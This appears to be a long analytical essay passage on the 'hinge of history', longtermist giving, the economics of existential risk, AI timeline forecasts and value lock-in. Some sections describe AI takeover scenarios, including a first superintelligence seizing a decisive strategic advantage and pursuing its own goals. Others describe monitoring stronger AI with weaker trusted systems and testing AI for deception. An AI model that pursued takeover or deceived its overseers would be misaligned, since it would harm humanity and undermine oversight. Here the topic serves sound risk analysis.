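The calculation about unity is weaker than it looks, because risk need not fall in proportion to the strength of the motive. If two rivals build dangerous weapons mainly out of fear of each other, a treaty that both can enforce might remove most of the danger at once. But Thorstad is right that this only describes a possibility and gives no reason to expect it.

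Technology might make humanity safe without requiring much wisdom. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Shulman, who thinks it quite likely that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people against every natural disaster. Ord gives examples of technologies that would also help against human-made pandemics. Laboratories can now read all the genetic material in a wastewater sample, which could reveal an unknown virus before anyone has symptoms. Filters and ultraviolet light can clean the air in shared buildings. These defences don't require people to behave better, and they are of little use to an attacker. They make a fall in pandemic risk more plausible, but they would not reduce the other large risks on Ord's list.

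### Will richer societies buy safety?

In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, suggested that a time of perils could arise for an economic reason, because humanity has become advanced enough to destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Economists had already described a similar pattern, the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises while a country industrialises, then falls once its people would rather have cleaner air than more goods. Similarly, as people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should move workers and research into safety.

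Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two objections. The first is that risk in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Moving workers into safety does not always reduce the risk from technology. Deflecting a large asteroid, for instance, would require new technology, and Ord himself thinks developing it would be a bad idea because it could also be used to steer asteroids towards Earth.

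Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, present a new model that they believe meets this objection. In this model, a higher level of technology, *A*, directly raises risk. *A* also sets the maximum that people could consume. They consume a share *x* of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous processes or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*, where *β* is greater than *α*.

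Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, risk doubles. If people instead keep their consumption constant, *x* halves and risk falls to half its original level. They could consume up to 41% more than before without raising risk above that original level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who call safety "a luxury", show that even a planner who gives little weight to the distant future would eventually choose falling risk, as long as the value of extra consumption falls fast enough.

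Risk also has to fall quickly enough. If it is one in six this century and halves every century after that, humanity has about a 70% chance of never destroying itself. If it instead goes from 1/6 to 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 and so on, the risk per century still approaches zero, but the sum of those risks grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually.

The model also connects the time of perils to economic growth. If the danger depends on the level of technology, a society that stops at a dangerous level will eventually be destroyed there, and one that grows faster spends less time at each level. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may be high. Fast growth could therefore shorten the time of perils and make the present more unusual. But this depends on where the risk comes from. If each invention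 carries its own one-time chance of disaster, faster growth fits the same total risk into fewer years.

Thorstad's second objection is harder to answer. The fall in risk requires good policy, but each country would rather have others pay for safety, and politicians have to win the next election. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall. In a comment quoted in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman argued that fear of conquest can lead states to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they become.

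The evidence so far is mixed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that data seem consistent with economic models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth. Ord notes that efforts to limit climate change have lowered emissions. But he also found that spending on defences against the next pandemic was disappointing in Britain after Covid, and worse in the United States, even though both countries are rich and had just seen how expensive a pandemic can be.

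Even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, their argument does not show that risk will peak in our lifetimes. In Aschenbrenner's original model, risk could keep rising for several centuries. People nearer the peak would then have more danger to prevent than we do, and more money and knowledge for doing so.

### Would other planets make us safe?

Settling space could also end this danger. Sagan thought that every civilisation must become spacefaring to survive, and Parfit similarly argued in his 2015 talk that the most dangerous period will be over once people live on several planets. He said that nuclear war was probably not one of the ways human history might soon end, and gave a very large asteroid as the simplest example of one.

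Living on several planets would greatly reduce the risk if disasters struck each planet independently. If each faced a one in six risk per century, the chance of losing two in the same century would be 1 in 36, and the chance of losing three would be 1 in 216. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are independent in this way, but they are a tiny part of the risk. MacAskill puts the yearly chance of a collision with a large asteroid at about 1 in 100 million, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. Many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than any large wild animal, and have technology to help them through the cold years that would follow an impact.

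Human-made disasters could spread beyond one planet. Most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from misaligned AI, and MacAskill thinks a hostile superintelligence would find it only a little harder to kill everyone on two planets than on one. He says much the same about permanent totalitarianism and powerful doomsday cults. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over the Earth, or that people who could release a pathogen on Earth would be unable to send it to Mars.

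Distance would help protect people if they lived around many stars, because nothing travels faster than light and distant settlements might have years of warning. But settlement on that scale is probably thousands of years away. MacAskill thinks we may remain mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and perhaps in the solar system for much longer. Light takes about an hour to cross the asteroid belt from one side to the other, so one group could still influence the whole of a civilisation confined to the solar system.

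MacAskill nevertheless thinks that our living on a single planet is an important argument that this is the hinge of history, for reasons that have little to do with safety. Civilisation is still small, so a given sum of money is an unusually large share of its wealth, and one person can communicate with almost anyone else instantly. An interstellar civilisation would lose both advantages. But people in the next few centuries will probably have them too, so these advantages give us little reason to spend now rather than save for a century or two.

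### What Parfit meant

MacAskill's version of the hinge of history claim fits badly with the time of perils because it assumes a vast future population. Mogensen objects that if we knew this claim was true, we would also know that humanity will survive for a very long time, so preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Parfit used "hinge of history" to mean nearly the opposite, a time when what we do matters so much because our survival is especially uncertain.

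MacAskill comes close to this when he suggests Parfit would accept that *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever. Mogensen proposes a different fix, saying that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely can still accept that.

The change matters most for the base rate argument. MacAskill assumes a trillion trillion future people, so the starting probability that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the present generation, of 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, the probability of being among the million is 1 in 7,700. The starting probability is at least a tenth of that, or 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

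The inductive argument still holds after the change of wording, because it compares us only with later people to whom we could pass resources. It does assume that such people will exist. If the risk of extinction is one in six per century, there is a 69% chance that anyone will be alive in 200 years to use a fund started today. For the donor, this risk is like losing 0.18% of the fund each year, which is small compared with 5% interest. The risk of extinction is therefore a weak reason to spend now, unless the money would be unusually effective at reducing it.

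## How soon is transformative AI expected, and how good are the forecasts?

Misaligned AI makes up most of the risk in Ord's estimate, and AI is also the main reason to expect growth to accelerate. If powerful AI is a century away, neither the risk nor the faster growth makes the present much of an exception. Many forecasters now expect powerful AI within a few years, but their definitions of it vary.

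### What the forecasts date

Some forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" for AI that can also do exceptional things such as developing a scientific theory or composing a symphony. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his test for minimal AGI. A system passes if it can do every typical task and teams with full access to it then search for months without finding a weak point. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

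Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, uses "AGI" only for the full range of human abilities. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him asking for a system that could produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new kind of art, as Picasso did. Legg and Hassabis could therefore give dates several years apart without disagreeing.

Other forecasts are about AI research itself. The AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives dates for an "Automated Coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. People might still choose which experiments to run. If AI systems did that too, they could design their own successors, a process known as recursive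 self-improvement.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so it may come years after AGI or automated research. A laboratory could automate its own research while most offices still used AI for minor tasks such as editing emails.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The best-known data on AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR has a collection of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has timed skilled, paid professionals on most of them. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard a task the agent can manage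 rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

The model behind the first ChatGPT had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the original trend was a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

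The newest figures are the least reliable. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is long enough. Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of about one year of work. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, in early 2026, was 4 hours at 80%. But the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that agents do far worse in real work than in tests. Using the companies' own data, he finds that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.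 (He has adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools.)

The table shows when the 80% horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours if it kept doubling at a steady rate.

| Starting point | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours in April 2026 (METR's tests) | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| 16 minutes in October 2026 (work inside OpenAI) | spring 2031 | spring 2034 |

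A fifteenfold gap between AI's time horizon in tests and in real work delays the forecast date by only two or three years, provided that the real-work horizon doubles as quickly as the test horizon. Naam thinks it does not. He finds that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in March its agents completed 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. Agents' ability to finish long tasks some of the time therefore seems to be improving faster than their reliability on short ones, but a company that wants to do without engineers needs reliable agents.

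### Scenarios and models

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the next few years. In the summary given by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Such a story is partly meant to provide something definite to compare with events. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and calculated that at 75% of that pace the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method assumes that the scenario has the course of events right and only the speed wrong. The course was also wrong in at least one respect, since in the story China has merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and this does not seem to have happened.

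The project's preferred model starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI as without it, a gain of 1 times their normal speed. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19, would amount to an Automated Coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

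The result depends heavily on the starting figure. One METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, the same calculation would give 44 months and a date in early 2030.

The project also extrapolates time horizons and the revenue of AI companies. Kokotajlo gets nearly the same date from all three methods, which he takes as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the inputs to all three by judgement, and they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

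Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In January 2026 they moved their date for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, as the Romanian site HotNews.ro reported in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). By April, rapid progress in coding had moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The mid-2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier again. One member of the project, who thinks the model is too confident, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the project's latest forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make them too early.

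### Surveys and forecasting platforms

A survey's median is useful if the respondents know something about the subject and their errors roughly cancel out, but it also depends on how they read the question. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, down from 2060 in the previous year's survey. But in the same 2023 survey, they gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Machines that do every task better than people could do every job, so most of that 69-year gap must come from the wording.

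Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The economists surveyed about growth thought rapid AI progress by 2030 unlikely, but people who sign up to forecast AI progress expect it much sooner. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes these forecasters, with the caveat that this is an oversimplification, as junior AI professionals who think such AI might have horrible consequences.

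Forecasting platforms combine predictions that people can revise at any time. On Metaculus, the largest, users forecast when a general AI system will first pass a set of cognitive and robotic tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. In February 2025 the community forecast was mid-2030, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* noted. By early 2026 it was about November 2033, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). The robotic tests may partly explain why these dates differ from forecasts that cover only cognitive work. Platforms can reward accuracy only after a question closes, so nobody has a track record on this one yet.

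### What developers expect

Hassabis has shortened his forecast several times. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he expected it around 2030. In October he said it was two to three years away. The middle of his range moved from 2033 to 2029 in ten months. In April he still listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems.

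Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人* from the Chinese news site IT之家. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls* reports that in September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, and that he said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

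Developers have also given dates for automated research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might fail at this completely. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 (Futunn 2026). By October he was telling economists and officials at an International Monetary Fund meeting that "the singularity is here", in a speech reprinted in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026). He meant that AI had begun to speed up science as a whole.

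These people have a stake in the answer. A company raising money benefits if investors believe its products will soon do most cognitive work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (2026) points out that Anthropic released striking figures about its use of AI days after filing to go public. Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously.

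Outside evidence suggests they are not simply exaggerating. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that a public risk report from August understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express explains in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

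METR takes no payment for this work, but Anthropic removed some of the evidence before publication, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration.

### Why change could be slow

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label does not imply that AI is unimportant. They argue that after a method is invented, someone has to build useful products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Adoption is slower still in medicine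 and other fields where errors are dangerous, because people need good evidence that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with more and more human work consisting of supervising AI.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, accepts that very powerful AI is coming but expects people to hold it back. He doubts that AI will take as long to spread as electricity, which the United States took 40 years to distribute well, but he thinks people he knows at Anthropic are very wrong to expect everything to change in a year or two. Marcus is more sceptical about the technology itself and does not expect AGI this decade.

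<br>

AI systems' abilities are also very uneven. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen than for software tasks, partly because the models see poorly. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The first figure alone would be a badly misleading guide to how close the company was to automating its research.

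By late 2026, though, AI had done things that few sceptics expected so soon. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof filled 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Clark's examples from earlier in the year include viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI and AI-assisted solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Claude also writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its software. The company's engineers produce about eight times as many lines as before, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain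 in productivity.

The Riemann proof makes it hard to argue that AI can only repackage what people already know, but it is weaker evidence about how AI will affect the economy. Proving a theorem is an unusually clear task, and a computer can check the proof, whereas most jobs involve vague goals, other people and results that are hard to judge. Hassabis had said in January that finding a great conjecture is much harder than solving one. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of AI's 2026 results in mathematics without changing their view of how long hospitals will take to reorganise.

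Their argument is less convincing for AI research. AI companies can adopt their own tools immediately, without first persuading cautious customers, and much of their work is code. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with fast adoption. AI research could therefore be largely automated before the rest of the economy has changed much, and there might be far less time to influence how the most powerful systems turn out than the decades the sceptics expect.

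Even in AI research, results depend heavily on the task. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up a small AI training program that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The two best were GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview made training code run 52 times as fast, probably because the original code left more room for improvement.

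### How past forecasts turned out

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. ABC Money says the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 expected to solve machine intelligence in one summer, though in their written proposal they promised only a significant advance. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

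Simon and Newell based their forecast on programs that could prove theorems in logic, which people find hard, rather than on a measured trend. They expected machines to do the rest of human thinking soon afterwards, but seeing and moving turned out to be much harder for machines than logic. Anyone who infers from the Riemann proof that AI will soon be able to do every job risks the same mistake.

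Recent forecasters, by contrast, have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three standard tests, which cover competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. That comes to about 6% a year if the chance is spread evenly over 15 years, but AI solved or helped solve one little more than a year after the forecast.

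METR's finding also surprised people who follow AI closely. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Developers can still overestimate the speed of progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. More than a year later, Anthropic said AI was writing a little over 80% of the company's own code.

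The better forecasts have mostly been specific and short-range. For 2025, the median forecasts of benchmark scores were about right, but forecasters overestimated public concern about AI and underestimated revenue. Customers spent more on AI than even these optimistic forecasters expected, which is some evidence against slow adoption. Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* did well over a longer period, although it predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it happened, and predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. One good forecast by one person is limited evidence, especially since readers remember the forecasters who were right.

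Success at predicting test scores is also weak evidence that forecasters can predict when AGI will arrive. Anyone can check a forecast of a test score, but nobody knows which score would mean that a company no longer needs its researchers.

### Does MacAskill's complaint still hold?

In 2022 MacAskill complained that the evidence for transformative AI arriving soon consisted of informal arguments, without data or trend extrapolation. This was a little unfair even then, because Legg had based his forecast on the expectation that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had also used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation transformative AI might need, and had projected when someone could afford it. But her estimates ranged over many orders of magnitude, and there was little data on how AI performed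 in real work.

Much more data is available now, and MacAskill himself uses it in his work with Moorhouse. They start from the computation used to train leading models, which has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training add roughly another threefold. The combined effect is equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30-fold a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total.

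The trends do not show when AI will be able to replace human researchers. Forecasters have to choose a threshold, such as a one-year time horizon or a twentyfold speedup, and they have little to base it on. In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. MacAskill's complaint still applies to such judgements.

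Forecasts of when AI will be as transformative as the industrial revolution still rest mostly on judgement, whereas forecasts of the Automated Coder now rest partly on measurement. Economists have detailed models of how automation affects growth, but the results depend on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that people still do, and there is no long record of that to extrapolate.

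## If AI comes soon, can the work still be left to later people?

MacAskill concludes from the inductive argument only that influence will be greater for "those future people who we can pass resources on to". People in 2126 may know far more than we do about ethics and technology, but they can't use our money if humanity has died out by then, or if a dictator controls everything they might have changed. If AI systems take over AI research around 2030, as the shorter forecasts imply, the only later people we can usefully pass resources to may be those living in the next few years.

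MacAskill accounts for this risk as a discount rate. In the model he takes from Trammell, a yearly chance of extinction or lock-in reduces the expected value of saving but doesn't change how influential each date is. Both premises of the inductive argument can therefore be true even if saving is a mistake. At 5% interest, for example, a 5% yearly chance of extinction or lock-in is enough to make a fund's expected value shrink.

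Short timelines could also weaken the case for saving resources for later, even if the future is not yet settled. Some safety work has to be done before the systems it concerns exist, and very fast change might leave people no time to learn.

### The first superintelligence

The view MacAskill calls Value Lock-In is closely associated with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety. In their account, one AI system might improve itself recursively and, within days or weeks, become more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It could then do what it wanted with people and with every resource it could reach among the stars. It would act on human values if its makers had managed to give it those, and otherwise on its own goals. Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence "might well get a decisive strategic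 advantage", a lead so large that nobody could stop it. He thought that dealing with it was probably the last challenge humanity would face.

On this view, influence over time is nearly flat except for one spike. MacAskill adds in a note that people who live shortly before the spike could also matter a great deal, because they might prevent an earlier extinction or shape the values of the people alive when it comes. A donor who accepts the view should therefore make sure her money has its effect before the first superintelligence, though not necessarily this year. If she knew it would arrive in 2040, she could invest until 2035, but nobody knows the date, which is the main reason waiting is dangerous.

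For one system to settle everything, AI has to speed up its own improvement quickly, one system has to get far ahead of its rivals, and its goals then have to stay fixed. All three are open to doubt. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research group Forethought, gave only even odds that better AI software would keep accelerating its own improvement. The estimates of *r* from September 2026, which were all above 1, suggest somewhat better odds. But Davidson also thought that a software explosion might stop after making algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a lead of that size might not be enough to overpower everyone else.

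MacAskill is more confident of an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that make more robots and chips. That would probably come later than a software explosion, and people would have more time to respond.

### Lock-in without a decisive moment

The range of possible futures could also narrow sharply without an AI seizing power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI would let people preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and build institutions that pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They call a feature of the world locked in once far fewer outcomes are likely than before, even if the feature keeps changing.

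In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a country or alliance that dominates the world could write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It would build police and military robots that obey the constitution, store copies of the AGI in several places, and occasionally start up an original copy to check that the working ones have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

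Past regimes changed because their rulers died, the next generation wanted something else, and inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. Advanced technology could remove each of these causes. Rulers might live indefinitely, or put copies of themselves in every ministry, as MacAskill imagines Stalin doing. They could choose the preferences of the AI systems that made up most of the next generation. A civilisation that had made nearly every possible discovery would face no more disruptive inventions. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them permanently.

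A regime would not need all of this at the start. If it could secure itself for ten years, it could use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

People might not do this even if they could. The constitution in MacAskill's example requires a dominant power that wants to bind its successors and can make an AI system follow a complicated text reliably. His own estimate is much more moderate than Bostrom's picture. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, much of what is undecided today will still be undecided in 2100, when people should know more than we do.

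### Work that has to come first

Even if lock-in is a long way off, some work is useful only before a particular event. Before people hand important decisions to a powerful AI system, for example, they need a way to test whether it is deceiving its users. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor point out that the most promising defences against AI takeover use weaker, trusted systems to monitor and train stronger ones. These defences work less well if the stronger systems arrive suddenly.

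Early work can also look useless at the time. MacAskill attended seminars on Bostrom's book in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating because he thought the ideas were too speculative to have much effect. He now says he was wrong and that the ideas have been enormously influential.

An obvious reply is that only alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals we intend, needs to come first. If people solve it, superintelligence can help them with everything else, and if they fail, nothing else will matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, accepts part of this. There is little point in paying people to search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also postpone most work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping people's preferences.

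They think other problems cannot wait, such as a human seizure of power. A president or the head of an AI company already has money, staff and authority, so AI could be much less capable and still help him take over a country than it would have to be to take one over by itself from nothing. Such a coup could therefore come before superintelligence, and its leaders would then control the superintelligence that might have undone it.

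Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of getting everything, so they have a reason to agree now that the winner will share. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

Other tasks take years. Countries negotiate treaties slowly however good their advisers are, and the politicians in office when superintelligence arrives will have won their elections before then. Governments are likely to make major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last important agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

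MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend early work on the character of AI systems, because norms set now could carry over to superintelligent advisers. In an interview summarised by Wiblin (2026) in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill says that a handful of people inside AI companies now decide how these systems behave. Their choices could matter in a constitutional crisis, or when companies use today's systems to design the next ones.

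All these tasks have deadlines, which is a strong reason to fund them in time. It is a much weaker reason for an altruist to spend all her money, because there may not be enough good projects of this kind to spend it on.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that every discovery and invention of the century after 1925 had arrived within ten years. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

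AI would speed up research without speeding up human brains, elections or court cases. If people's thoughts and conversations sped up equally, history would merely happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speedup in research alone to a century of technological change at the normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions can be slow even in an emergency. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice. At ten times the present pace, about ten months' worth of progress would happen in that month.

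This threatens the inductive argument directly, because the argument depends on people learning over time. People in 1970 could avoid some of the mistakes of 1920 because they had fifty years to notice them. Someone in 2033 may know many more facts than we do and still understand her own situation less well than we understand ours, because hers is changing much faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that such rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress, but MacAskill recommends slowing the intelligence explosion. If governments managed to slow it, people would regain some of the time they need to learn, and leaving decisions to later people would make more sense.

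### Why a short wait might pay

The same acceleration could make people a few years ahead much better placed than we are. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that need few slow experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, and think AI might also outperform people at philosophy and ethics. If it does, donors in 2033 could have a century's worth of new moral ideas. The inductive argument's conclusion that later people know better would still be true, but donors would wait seven years instead of a hundred.

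There are small signs of this already. MacAskill says ChatGPT helped him work out the mathematics of a new theory in population ethics, which he wouldn't have had the training to do alone. AI can also improve ordinary beliefs. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

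A donor can be right to leave money to later people even if they might not find a better use for it. In one of MacAskill's examples, our best option is worth 1 unit of good, and a later person's best option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5. She would do 1.25 units of good on average, so we should give her the money. If her chance of finding the better option were only 10%, her average would be 0.65, and we should spend the money ourselves.

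The resources may also grow quickly. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and Wiblin reports that donations through the movement recently grew by 40% to 50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion. Each dollar might also buy more later. Once AI systems can do safety research as well as people, a donor could pay to run as many copies as she could afford, without recruiting or training anyone. By contrast, MacAskill and Taylor think it would be hard today to spend tens of billions of dollars well in the time the shortest forecasts allow.

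Two things could reduce these gains. As the danger becomes more obvious, governments will probably spend more on preventing it, so an extra donor will make less difference. And better knowledge helps only if people act on it. MacAskill's main worry about the treatment of AI systems that might have feelings is that people will know what they ought to do and not care. Anyone can find out how factory farms treat animals, he says, but most people choose not to.

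### Five years or a hundred

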